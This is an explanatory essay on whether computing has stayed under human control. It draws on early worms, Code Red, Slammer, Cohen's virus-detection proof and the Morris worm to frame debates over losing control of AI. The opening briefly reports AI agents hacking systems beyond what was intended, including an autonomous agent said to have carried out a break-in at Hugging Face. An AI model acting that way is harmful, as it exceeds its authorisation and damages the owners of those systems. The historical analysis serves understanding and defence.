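# Worms, Flash Crashes and Outages: Has Computing Stayed Under Human Control?

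## What would it mean for computing to have stayed under human control?

Since the 1940s people have written instructions for computers to carry out, and the result has usually been more or less what somebody wanted. A few exceptions are famous. The Morris worm, a self-copying program, clogged much of the early internet in 1988. Stuxnet, sabotage software aimed at an Iranian nuclear plant, turned up in 2010 on computers far from the plant. In the flash crash of May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. In July 2024 a faulty security update crashed millions of Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

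These cases often come up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) because they bear on the claim that computers have always done what people direct them to do, and that people should therefore expect future systems to do the same.

The claim has plenty of defenders. In *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, Gyges (2026) wrote in November that AI pretty much does what people tell it to do and that anyone unhappy with it can unplug it. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports that the chipmaker's head called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense". The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, takes the opposite view. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as a sign that control is slipping, because an autonomous agent running on OpenAI's models carried out the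 whole attack.

This dispute goes back to at least 1960, when Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960) described a popular view that a machine can produce only what people put into it, so people must be able to intervene at any time. He rejected this view completely. Checkers programs of the day could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play, using tactics that nobody had foreseen. He granted that people can probably come to understand any machine they build, but he worried that a machine that works faster than its makers can think may finish the job before they understand it.

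That same year the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected computers to do the routine work "under ultimate human control". The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent AI is a tool* quotes the passage. But he admitted that people might end up involved more to help the machines than to be helped by them.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, makes a blunt modern case for the claim in a post arguing that software is the set of instructions humans give to machines, and that the machines have an on-off switch. Yet the group concedes in the same post that an autonomous weapon can get "out of control" and kill people unintentionally, just as a train or a car can, and it attributes this to human failure. So Wiener and the Internet Governance Project could agree on every fact of an accident and still disagree about whether anyone had lost control, because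 they mean different things by the word. More detail about worms or stock markets will not resolve that disagreement.

### Setting goals and getting them

aelkus (2019), in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, contrasts several conceptions of human control over machines and finds that each defines human agency very differently. One of them has to do the work in what follows, and the most usable comes from Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They noticed that much of the writing on loss of control, including work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues on AI systems operating outside human control, never says what control is. They define it themselves as the ability to set an attainable goal, one that would not come about by itself, and to achieve it reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, since it happens whatever anyone does. Nobody controls an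 honest lottery win either, because a person may get it but can't get it reliably.

The definition, unusually, starts from what a person wants and treats the machine only as a means. It allows for someone who has complete command of a machine but doesn't get what they want, and for someone who gets it without touching the machine.

Chin and colleagues set four requirements for control, most of them taken from cybernetics and the study of management. The first is that somebody must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. For example, an office might have a small program that emails a sales report to two hundred people every Monday. If the employee who set it up has left and nobody else has the password, the report still goes out on time, but the office has lost control of it in a minor way because nobody there can change what the program does.

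Human control also requires a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing what a system does, deciding what to change, and intervening. If a nightly backup sends its "backup failed" messages to a mailbox that nobody opens, the loop has lost its sensing step. The owner learns of the failure only when her disk dies, though she could have fixed it in five minutes at any point in the previous year. Wiener compared this condition to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles are sound but he falls because he can't sense the position of his body.

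Control also requires capacity. A system needs enough possible responses to match the disturbances it faces, which Chin and colleagues, following the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, call requisite variety. A ticket website that can serve 1,000 buyers a minute works well until 50,000 arrive. Capacity depends on time as well as size, so an administrator who checks the server once a day has too little of it, however good she is at repairs. Chin and colleagues also separate what a system can do from what it will actually do. If the ticket site could rent more servers but the finance department has capped the budget, its effective capacity is the number of buyers it can serve within that budget.

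The remaining requirement is that the smaller goals serve the larger one. Suppose a company tunes its spam filter to catch as much junk as possible. The filter meets that target by catching nearly all of it, but it also blocks a job offer to one of the users, who misses the job as a result.

Chin and colleagues express this as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), where *g* is a goal and *s* is the system someone uses to pursue it. The function's value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system reliable enough, and "no" otherwise. A person is in control of a goal if some system available to them makes the value "yes". The notation adds only a little, because "plausible" and "reliable" remain matters of judgement, but it makes clear that a person can be in control of one goal and not of a closely related one. For example, someone who releases a self-copying program may be able to make it spread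 but unable to limit how far.

Control also comes at different levels. A delivery company controls its deliveries by setting routes and bonuses, while its drivers steer the trucks. If a road closes and the company sends the parcels by rail, it abandons the planned route but still meets its larger goal of delivering them. This is why Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, can want people to remain in control of AI without requiring a person to approve its every action.

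Nobody meets all four requirements perfectly, and Chin and colleagues say that absolute control is impossible. They add that loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time. So if "always" in the claim means "without exception", the claim is false whatever the incident reports show. A fairer reading, which could turn out true or false, is that people have kept control of the goals that mattered most, or regained it before the damage became permanent.

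### Four questions inside "it did what it was told"

Arguments over particular incidents tend to go wrong in a simpler way. "It did what it was told" can answer any of four questions, and people slide from one to another without noticing. A dull example pulls them apart. An employee leaving on holiday sets her mailbox to reply automatically to whatever comes in. A message arrives from a supplier whose mailbox does the same, and the two mailboxes answer each other all night, several thousand times. (Most mail software now has a guard against this.)

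Computing could be said to have stayed under human control in the sense that programs follow their code. Leaving faulty hardware aside, they always do. This is as true of a worm as of a pocket calculator, and the computer that the worm breaks into also runs its own flawed code exactly as somebody wrote it. If the claim about computing means only this, it is correct, but no incident could ever count against it and it gives nobody any reason to feel safe.

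*Did it do what its author wanted?* It plainly did not. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* traces this gap between intention and result to human language and society, in which people have never been able to specify their intentions fully and have relied on one another's judgement to fill in the rest. Conventional software has no such judgement. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, describes older AI systems as literal executors, giving the example of a chess engine that can beat any human but never register that a game was pointless. Gyges relies on the same gap to defend recent AI agents, pointing out that those that broke into important systems had instructions to hack and merely hacked the wrong things. That is a good answer to the question about code, but it concedes that the agents did not do what their author wanted.

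*Could its author stop it?* The employee could have stopped it with one click at her desk, but not while she was flying over the Atlantic with her phone off. Authority to stop a system is of little use without access to it and a reason to check on it. Wiener imagined a man who programs his bottle factory for maximum output. He has the authority to halt production, but unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have halted it six months earlier.

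*Could anyone stop it?* The company's mail administrator could have shut down the mailbox if something had woken him. The off-switch argument is about this question, and in principle the answer is nearly always yes, because every computer has a plug and someone nearby who can pull it. But how much is lost by pulling the plug, and how long it takes to work out which one to pull, vary from case to case. Wiener applied the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice to this question. The boy sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. The charm that stops the broom may well have been in the master's library, but the boy might have drowned while looking it up.

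Timing also matters because it separates control from oversight. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" only for measures that work before or during operation to prevent a failure. They class finding and repairing a failure afterwards as oversight. Control in their sense needs either limits defined in advance or a person exercising judgement in real time, and only the limits will work for a device as fast as an engine's fuel injector. An administrator who comes in at nine and shuts down the mailbox is exercising oversight, which ends the episode but doesn't show that anybody was in control at three in the morning.

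### Whose control?

The four questions judge control by the author's wishes, which is backwards for malicious software. A thief might plant a program on a clinic's computer that sends him the new patient records every night. The program follows its code and does what its author wants, and he can switch it off whenever he likes. A human is in control by every test so far, yet the clinic can no longer achieve its goal of keeping its records private.

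Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to somebody. The claim that computers do what "people" direct obscures this because it doesn't specify which people. A successful attack confirms the claim if "people" means the attacker and refutes it if "people" means the owner of the machine. Chin and colleagues also observe that people can lose control through disruption alone, without anything else gaining it. If a program runs far beyond its author's plans and jams other people's machines, neither the author nor the owners get what they wanted.

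Most of the early cases involve software of this kind. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without a person's help. A *virus* copies itself by inserting its code into other programs or files, so it usually spreads when somebody opens or shares one of them. Newspapers use "virus" for both. The *payload* is the part of malicious software that does its intended work, such as deleting files or stealing passwords, rather than the part that spreads it. A worm with no payload can still do harm, because copying uses up processing time and network capacity.

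A worm often gets into a machine through an *exploit*, which is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to make a computer do what its owner did not permit. A *patch* is a change to the software that closes the flaw. Installing a patch keeps new copies of the worm out but usually doesn't remove a copy that has already got in. The trouble can therefore continue long after a patch is released, both on machines that were already infected and on those whose owners haven't installed it.

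### What to ask of each case

Motives are hard to establish after the fact, and "control" invites argument even with a definition in hand. Five plainer questions have answers that investigators can usually find, or at least estimate:

1. What effect did the people responsible intend? Where they never said, the code and the choice of targets may give some indication.
2. What did the system actually do, to whose machines or money, and how far did that depart from the intention?
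3. How long did it take anyone to notice, and was it the author, a victim or a bystander who noticed?
4. What means of stopping it existed, who held them, and which one worked? A stop that somebody had prepared in advance is better evidence of control than one that somebody stumbled on.
5. What damage lasted after it stopped? A lost afternoon and a wrecked machine both count as harm, but only the afternoon leaves the owner free to carry on as before.

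## Why is self-copying code hard to steer once it is released?

The first programs called worms did useful work, and their creators had permission to run them. John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network and many sat idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how they ran shared jobs on the idle machines. They took the name from a 1975 novel by John Brunner, in which a "tapeworm" program gets loose in a network and nobody can kill it.

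A Xerox worm consisted of segments, each running on a different machine. A segment queried one Alto computer after another until it found a free one, asked it to restart from the network, and supplied a copy of itself as the program to load. The segments exchanged status reports, and when one stopped reporting, the others found a replacement. Nobody could force an Alto to restart over the network, so a machine joined only if its own software accepted the request. Shoch and Hupp left out any code for writing to disks, in case a colleague had left one in the drive. Their worms put a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, placed wake-up calls by telephone, drew animation frames in parallel, and tested the network connections between as many as 120 machines.

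Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight as a test, and the next morning they found that dozens of Altos had crashed. If someone restarted one, the worm spread to it within moments and it crashed again. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that it could still recruit a new machine but could not run there. The worm was designed to replace any machine it lost, so after each crash the surviving segments would have recruited another Alto, which crashed in turn, until machines were down all over the building.

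The researchers could not tell which Altos still held live segments, and some of the machines were in rooms that were locked that morning. But out of what they call an "ill-formed but very real concern", they had designed every segment to stop when it received a special packet (a short message on the network), whatever else it was doing. They sent the packet and the worm stopped. About 100 crashed machines remained, and somebody had to walk up to each one because a crashed Alto could not respond to the network.

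This loss of control was relatively mild, since a stop prepared in advance worked and the damage amounted to a morning of restarts. But nobody had been watching overnight, and Shoch and Hupp never fully understood what made worms grow like this, though they found some contributing causes. For example, if a two-segment worm spans a cable and somebody unplugs the repeater in the middle, each segment loses contact with the other. Each then correctly follows its rule, which is to treat the lost segment as dead and recruit a new partner. When the cable is reconnected, there are four segments instead of two.

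To fix this, they had the segments exchange more information and added a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could automatically shrink or shut down a worm that grew past set limits. After the test period, the worms ran without trouble until someone deliberately stopped them, and one ran for more than a month. So people can control self-copying code, at least when they can monitor the whole network and their colleagues have agreed to the experiment.

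### How fast a worm spreads

On the open internet nobody has that view, and the machines belong to strangers. The simplest kind of internet worm picks addresses at random and tries to break into whatever it finds there. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a short equation to the growth of one such worm, Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001:

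d*a*/d*t* = *K* *a* (1 − *a*)

- *a* is the fraction of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected, from 0 to 1.
- *t* is time, here in hours.
- d*a*/d*t* is the rate at which that fraction grows.
- *K* is the number of new machines that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean.

If a fraction *a* of *N* vulnerable machines are infected, then *Na* machines are looking for others to infect. Each would infect *K* more per hour if all the vulnerable machines it found were clean, but a fraction *a* of them already have the worm, so it infects only *K*(1 − *a*). The total rate of new infections is therefore *NaK*(1 − *a*) per hour, which grows exponentially at first and slows as clean machines run out. Epidemiologists use the same equation for diseases that spread by random contact.

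*K* depends on how fast each copy sends probes and how common vulnerable machines are. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible internet addresses of the kind these worms used. With 360,000 vulnerable machines at those addresses, about one random probe in 12,000 hits a target.

The equation leaves out a good deal. Staniford and colleagues assume that *K* is the same for every machine, that nobody installs a patch while the worm is spreading, and that no firewalls get in the way. The equation also describes only an average outbreak. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red 100 times. After four hours it had infected 55 percent of its targets on average, but with a lucky start it could reach 80 percent or more. Whoever releases such a worm can't know which of these outbreaks they will get.

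Staniford and colleagues estimated *K* at about 1.8 per hour for Code Red. According to the equation, the ratio of infected to clean machines, *a*/(1 − *a*), grows by a factor of e^(*Kt*) in *t* hours. With one infected machine, the ratio starts at 1/(*N* − 1). It reaches 1 when half the machines are infected, which takes ln(*N* − 1)/*K* hours. For 360,000 machines, the logarithm is about 12.8, and dividing by 1.8 gives 7.1 hours.

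Two measurements of Code Red's spread agree fairly well. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown saw the fast-spreading version begin at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. The curve they fitted to their data reaches its midpoint at 16:00, and the curve that Staniford and colleagues fitted to one site's records reaches its midpoint just before 17:00. The worm infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, at a peak rate of 2,000 a minute.

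Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, was far quicker. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and they counted about 75,000 victims. It takes a little over 16 doublings to get from one machine to 75,000, so the equation puts the halfway point at about 2.3 minutes. (They also give *K* as 7 per minute, which strictly implies a doubling time nearer 6 seconds and a halfway point at 1.6 minutes. Either way the answer is under three minutes.)

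| Calculated time from a single infected machine | Code Red (360,000 machines) | Slammer (75,000 machines) |
|---|---|---|
| To 1 percent of targets | 4.6 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| To half | 7.1 hours | 2.3 minutes |
| To 90 percent | 8.3 hours | 2.7 minutes |

Both worms infect half their targets in less than twice the time they take to infect the first 1 percent. To stop Code Red while it was small, an administrator would have had to spot a few thousand infected machines scattered across the world. Two and a half hours after reaching that size, the worm had infected half its targets.

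Slammer took up to 10 minutes to infect 90 percent of its targets, where the equation predicts less than three, because its copies competed for network capacity. A copy of Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply, so it spent most of its time waiting. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send it as fast as its connection allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that one machine sent 26,000 probes a second. After about three minutes, the worm as a whole was sending 55 million a second. By then it had filled many of the links it needed to spread further, and some networks had collapsed under the load.

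The traffic Slammer generated as it spread also did the damage, since the worm had no payload. It interrupted cash machines, led to cancelled flights, and disabled data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Slammer's author, who has never been identified, had no obvious reason to want most of these effects.

People reacted to Slammer quickly by ordinary standards. The outbreak began shortly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday, half past midnight in New York, and within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's packets. This relieved the congested networks but saved almost no machines, because the worm had already reached nearly all the vulnerable ones. Code Red spread more slowly but still left hardly enough time to respond. CAIDA, an internet-measurement group in San Diego, considered 24 hours a reasonable estimate for a wide-scale human response, more than three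 times as long as Code Red needed to infect half its targets. Software repairs are slower still, because a patch takes days to write and test before anyone installs it.

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw Code Red exploited more than three weeks before the July outbreak, and one for Slammer's flaw about six months before that worm appeared. Computers with these patches were safe, so the outbreaks were preventable. But once a worm of this kind is running, people can't react quickly enough to limit how far it spreads. *Internet Quarantine* concludes that any defence able to contain a realistic worm would have to react automatically, within minutes.

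### Can a program recognise every virus?

An automatic defence has to recognise the code it should block, and in the 1980s Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, proved that no program can do this perfectly. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) also describes trials with a real virus. In November 1983 he wrote one for a shared Unix computer in eight hours and, with permission, released it five times. Each time it gave him full rights over the system in under an hour, and once in under five minutes. He kept the trials safe by carrying out every infection by hand, so the virus could not spread on its own, the ability that makes viruses hard to control. The administrators still banned further experiments.

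His proof works by contradiction and needs no knowledge of any particular computer.

1. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect detector, *D*. Given the text of any program, *D* always finishes, and it returns "virus" if the program would infect others and "clean" if it would not.
2. *D* is itself a program, so another program can contain it and run it. Write a program *P* that runs *D* on *P*'s own text. If the result is "virus", *P* exits and does nothing more. If the result is "clean", *P* infects another program.
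3. Suppose *D* returns "virus" for *P*. Then *P* exits without infecting anything, so *P* is not a virus and *D* is wrong.
4. Suppose *D* returns "clean". Then *P* infects another program, so *P* is a virus and *D* is wrong again.
5. *D* must return one of the two answers, and both are wrong. So the perfect detector assumed at the start cannot exist.

The argument also applies to worms if *P* copies itself to another machine instead of infecting a program. Evans notes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that similar arguments work for almost any interesting thing a program might do. He reaches Cohen's result differently, by showing that a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case.

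This theorem shows only that every detector gets some program wrong. A detector could still be right about every program anyone will ever encounter. Cohen pointed out that a particular virus can be easy to catch. His sample virus marked each infected file with "1234567" on the first line, and a few lines of code that refuse to run such files can stop it. The virus's author can then change the mark and the defender can update the check, and this exchange can repeat indefinitely.

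Cohen's further claim that no infection can exist that cannot be detected is, strictly speaking, false. Chess and White, in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, describe a virus that replaces part of its own code with a random program each time it spreads. For any detector, one possible form of the virus contains that detector and spreads only if the detector reports it clean. So nobody can write a detector for this virus that never makes a mistake, even with a sample and a complete analysis of it.

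Yet Chess and White expected these proofs to have little practical effect, because the programs that defeat a detector in them are artificial and no customer would complain about a false alarm over one. Real antivirus products both raise false alarms and miss viruses, and their makers choose the balance. Evans observes that a detector can avoid every false alarm by calling everything clean, or catch every virus by calling everything a virus. A system can also run a suspicious program without deciding whether it is a virus, by redirecting the program's changes to temporary copies of the files and then discarding the copies.

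The theorem rules out a perfect filter for worms, but it doesn't explain why the large worms got through. Slammer's packets were about as easy to recognise as malicious traffic can be, because they all went to one port (a numbered entry point on the receiving computer) that little important internet traffic used. But defenders had too little time, because somebody had to notice the worm and write a rule before any filter could block it.

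### Calling the copies back

A person who runs an ordinary program can change or stop it because it sits on a machine they control. A worm's author gives up this control by releasing it. The copies run on other people's computers, and the author can usually reach them only through whatever access the worm itself provides. Mistakes in the code stay in the copies already released. The first version of Code Red chose its targets from the same lists on every machine, so new copies tried addresses that earlier copies had already tried, and the worm spread slowly. A second worm corrected this a week later, but the copies already running continued as before. Slammer's author made two errors in the code for choosing random addresses, so many individual copies could never reach large parts of the internet. Together, the copies still covered the whole internet because they started from different points.

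Self-copying code can also infect more machines than an operator can clean one at a time. Code Red infected 360,000, and someone who cleaned one a minute without sleeping would need 250 days to get through them. Cleaned machines can also be reinfected. Restarting a server removed Code Red from its memory but left the flaw open, and on 19 July probes were arriving so often that many machines caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch. Cohen had foreseen this problem. He thought removal would probably fail on a system left running unless the cure could spread faster than the virus, or the owner cut off part of the system and cleaned it separately.

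The alternative to chasing copies is to have them stop themselves, as the Xerox worm did. The program must be written before release to respond to a stop signal, and the signal must be able to reach every copy. Shoch and Hupp met both conditions because all their worm's segments listened for the same packet on a network the two could use freely. Slammer was little more than an exploit and a loop that sent it out, so even its author could not signal it to stop. Some later worms contained a kill switch, a condition or signal that makes a running program stop, though their authors had not always intended it as one.

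Code Red's author programmed copies of the worm to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and flood the White House website with traffic instead. Each copy took the date from its machine's clock. At midnight UTC on 19 July, nearly all of them stopped spreading on schedule, but copies on some machines with the wrong date continued. When the schedule allowed spreading again on 1 August, these copies restarted the outbreak.

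By then, owners had been able to act for 11 days, and estimates differ on how many did. Staniford and colleagues measured a much lower *K*, about 0.7, and inferred that more than half of the vulnerable machines had been fixed. Moore, Shannon and Brown, however, counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of that day, three-quarters of the July figure. Most of the affected machines were patched within 16 days of the outbreak, but thousands were still unpatched after six weeks, and Code Red kept returning every month.

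## What did the Morris worm do that its author had not intended?

Almost thirteen years before Code Red, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that he couldn't stop either. He began writing it in October 1988, when the internet connected about 60,000 computers, mainly for research. Nobody had yet seen a program break into machines across that network without human help.

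The Second Circuit described Morris's aims in its ruling on his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991). He wanted to show how poor network security was by getting a worm onto a great many machines. The worm was supposed to use too little processing time to disturb anyone, leave only one copy on each computer, and be hard for other programmers to find or kill.

The judges did not need to test that account. Morris had argued that the government must prove he intended to cause a loss, but they held that it had to prove only that he intended to break in. The code partly supports his account. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, studied three reconstructions of it within weeks. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, found nothing that would destroy files. He took the mechanisms for limiting the worm's growth as a sign that its author had misunderstood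 how it would spread, not that he didn't care. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, was more cautious and warned that nobody could infer a motive from a program and that Morris might have wanted to clog the network. But it is hard to see why someone who wanted that would write code to remove surplus copies.

### The night of 2 November

Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis belonged to a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that analysed the worm. In *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989), they use mail logs from Cornell to trace its first tests to 19 October. According to the same logs, it was running there at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday 2 November, perhaps as a last trial. Morris released it from a computer at MIT so that nobody would connect it with Cornell.

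The worm could enter a computer in four ways. It used a debugging feature that many sites had left switched on in sendmail, their mail program, and a flaw in finger, a service for looking up other users. It also guessed passwords and exploited arrangements that let users of one machine log in to another without a password. It could run only on Sun-3 and VAX computers, and only under one family of the Unix operating system.

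The worm reached a gateway machine at the University of Utah at 11:49 p.m. Within an hour, that machine's load average, roughly the number of programs waiting to run, had climbed to 100. On a normal night it would have been below 10. Princeton's main computer crashed at a load average of 68. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), a set of papers that includes a chronology from the people who fought the worm, puts the number of infected machines at about 1,000 by 4 a.m.

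People quickly noticed that something was wrong, but several misread it. At MIT's Media Laboratory, Pascal Chesnais mistook the strange programs for a local fault. His group killed them, everything seemed normal, and they went out to dinner. They later worked out that the programs were arriving by mail. On Thursday morning, Purdue's machines were too overloaded to show Spafford his mail. He blamed a recurring hardware problem and asked for a restart. The Defense Communications Agency, which monitored the military part of the network, saw nothing unusual because the worm's traffic looked like ordinary activity.

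### The one-in-seven rule

The machines slowed down because the worm infected them repeatedly, a danger Morris had foreseen. According to the Second Circuit, he designed the worm to check whether each computer already had a copy, and to copy itself there only if the computer responded "no". But he worried that other programmers would protect their machines by making them respond "yes" falsely, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes".

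If the court's description is accurate, an infected machine that receives 70 queries answers "yes" to all of them and gets 10 more copies, one for every seven answers. Each new copy then sends queries of its own. If every machine in a group starts with one copy, and each copy sends 70 queries to the others, every machine has 11 copies after the first round. Each machine then receives 770 queries, which add another 110 copies, for a total of 121 after the second round. Real computers would have frozen long before the third.

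Morris attributed his mistake to underestimating the number of queries. Lowering the fraction from one in seven to one in 700 would only have slowed the growth. Each round would multiply the copies by 1.1 instead of 11, and every machine would still have 11 copies after about 25 rounds. The rule limited the proportion of queries that led to an extra copy, but it needed to limit the number of copies on each machine. The growth equation for Code Red levels off as clean machines run out, but the Morris worm could keep adding copies to machines it had already infected.

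Morris counted on restarts to clear the copies away, since a restart killed the worm and people typically shut a machine down every week or two. For that to work, each copy had to produce fewer than one extra copy, on average, before the next restart. If one in seven queries to infected machines produced an extra copy, each copy could send no more than about seven such queries in a week or longer. Yet one physics computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts to infect it between midnight and 7:30 that Thursday morning, all from Cornell. Under the one-in-seven rule the court described, 225 queries would add about 32 copies.

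The analyses of the code describe a different procedure. The worm did not ask before copying itself. It installed the new copy first, and that copy then looked for company:

1. In one case out of seven, chosen at random, the new copy skipped the check and never took part in one again. Spafford calls such copies "immortal".
2. Otherwise it tried to connect to a fixed port on its own machine, where an earlier copy might be listening.
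3. If it found one, the two exchanged identifying numbers and then a random number each.
4. If the random numbers added up to an even number, the newcomer marked itself to quit. If the sum was odd, the older copy did.

On these points the code is better evidence than the court's summary, which is closer to what Morris intended. The two versions agree on the reason for the exception. Spafford guessed from the code alone, before any trial, that it was there to defeat a fake copy planted to kill real ones. The two versions also give the same total if everything works. Of 70 new copies, 10 skip the check and stay, and the other 60 each lead to one removal, so the machine ends up with 10 more copies than before.

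Eichin and Rochlis found that the worm's check for other copies on the same machine failed if several copies started within about 5 to 20 seconds of one another. Each would look for a listener, find none, and try to become the listener itself. One would succeed, while the rest would give up trying but keep running, and no later copy could detect them.

The check also had time limits, some as short as ten seconds, and a copy that ran into any error kept running. A heavily loaded machine often missed the limits. Extra copies therefore slowed the machine, which made more checks fail and left more copies running. The court's account does not mention this feedback.

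Even a successful check had little effect at first, because a copy marked to quit only set a variable called "pleasequit" and kept running. Before it stopped, it had to collect its lists of machines and users, try the obvious passwords, and test ten words from its built-in dictionary against every account. During that time it used processing power and could attack other machines. Some defenders suggested setting the variable from outside, but this had almost no effect for the same reason.

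Spafford thought the one-in-seven exception was probably the main cause of the overload, while Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on the faults in the check. Nobody measured the two separately. The arithmetic suggests that the exception would have been enough by itself, given how often copies tried the same machines, and that the faults brought the overload on sooner. The check was the only limit on the worm, and Morris had weakened it because he feared that somebody else would use it to stop the worm.

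### Two attempts at control that failed

Morris soon realised that the worm was copying itself much faster than he had expected. Unlike the Xerox worm, it had no way to receive a stop signal, so he could only tell other people how to block it. He contacted Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 on Thursday morning to a mailing list for network specialists. Sudduth advised readers to turn off or repair finger, make sure sendmail lacked the debugging feature, and turn off a service for running programs remotely.

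This advice was valuable because Eichin and Rochlis knew of nobody else who had identified the finger flaw by then, and a detailed public description of it did not appear until 7:21 that evening. Until then, the worm kept infecting sites that had repaired only sendmail. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put the sendmail repair on one VAX and reconnected it to the network as a test, and the worm got back in.

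But the warning arrived too late to help. The Second Circuit attributes the delay to a clogged network. Eichin and Rochlis attribute it to a relay computer that handled mail for many other sites and was offline for most of the crisis. They say the message took 20 hours to get past the relay and another 6 to reach MIT, and the Department of Defense also gives a total of 26 hours. But the routing stamps that Eichin and Rochlis reproduce imply a longer delay, since the message left Harvard at 3:34 on Thursday morning and reached MIT at 5:59 on Saturday, just over 50 hours later.

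Administrators caused much of this disruption themselves. When they learned that the worm was coming in through sendmail, many of them shut down their mail. The worm had other ways in, and copies already running kept running, but the administrators could no longer get mail from the people working on a cure. Where the mail program served as a relay, shutting it down also cut off the sites that received their mail through it. According to Eichin and Rochlis, this delayed some critical messages by as much as twenty hours. Spafford sent out a warning at 8:18 on Thursday morning, and the University of Maryland received it at 9 p.m.

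Eichin and Rochlis rate disconnecting a site completely as very effective at stopping the worm, and it may have been the right choice for a single laboratory with work to protect. But it also kept other sites from getting whatever that laboratory had learned. The Defense Communications Agency disrupted communication without stopping the worm from spreading between networks. It closed the links between the military network and its civilian counterpart at 11:30 on Thursday morning, after the worm had already crossed them, and kept them closed for almost a day.

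### How programmers ended it

The General Accounting Office found in its report to Congress, *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), that no organisation was responsible for the internet as a whole and that users didn't know where to report the worm. The response fell to programmers at a few universities, most of whom already knew one another.

Keith Bostic at Berkeley posted the first repair shortly before 6 a.m. on Thursday. He provided a patch for sendmail and suggested renaming two standard tools, the compiler and the loader, which the worm needed to assemble itself on each new machine. Renaming them blocked the worm whichever way it came in, but inconvenienced anyone who used the tools for work. By Thursday evening a group at Purdue had found a simpler defense. The worm built its program under the name "sh" in a particular folder, and it failed if an administrator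 had already created a folder called "sh" there. An administrator could therefore protect a machine with one short command, which worked because Morris had written a careless test for whether the name was free.

Berkeley posted repairs for finger the same evening, although some arrived corrupted. By 5 a.m. on Friday the MIT team had finished turning the worm back into readable code. Both groups kept their outside connections open, so they could telephone each other and exchange files while they worked. Their success depended on having the source code for Unix and people who could read it. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no Unix expert on site, received conflicting instructions, and struggled to tell which to trust.

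Most sites were clear of the worm by Friday evening, about two days after its release. Stray copies kept trying to infect other machines until early December.

### How many machines, and what it cost

Most accounts give 6,000 as the number of computers the worm infected. The figure goes back to Thursday evening, when a Boston television crew came to MIT. Two MIT officials told the reporters that the internet had 60,000 machines and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 percent of MIT's 2,000. Their colleagues Eichin and Rochlis call the 10 percent "a pure guess". Reporters applied that percentage to the whole internet, and some then wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

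GAO noted that other sites did not have MIT's proportion of vulnerable machines. It cited a Harvard researcher who estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections after questioning users over the network. Spafford's estimate of less than 5 percent of machines also comes to under 3,000. These are estimates too, and a message from Stanford that week claimed the worm had hit most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines, which is hard to reconcile with the bottom of that range. Still, the lower estimate is at least based on asking people. The higher estimate of 6,000 has lasted better, and the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018), published for the thirtieth anniversary, repeats it.

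The cost of the worm is also uncertain. The Second Circuit put it at anywhere from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Virus Bulletin's *Morris Sentenced* reports that a commission at Cornell dismissed an industry claim of $96 million as grossly exaggerated, and that most informed observers accepted Spafford's figure of $200,000. That figure seems too low, since the estimates GAO obtained from just two government laboratories, Livermore and NASA's Ames Research Center, add up to $172,500. Nearly all of that was staff time. The worm destroyed no files, and machines could be used as before once they were clean.

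Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The worm's most durable result was the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, a government body whose chief scientist was Morris's father, brought together people from the affected sites. They agreed that personal contacts had saved them and that the next emergency would need a permanent centre to take reports and distribute repairs. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, founded CERT at Carnegie Mellon University soon afterwards.

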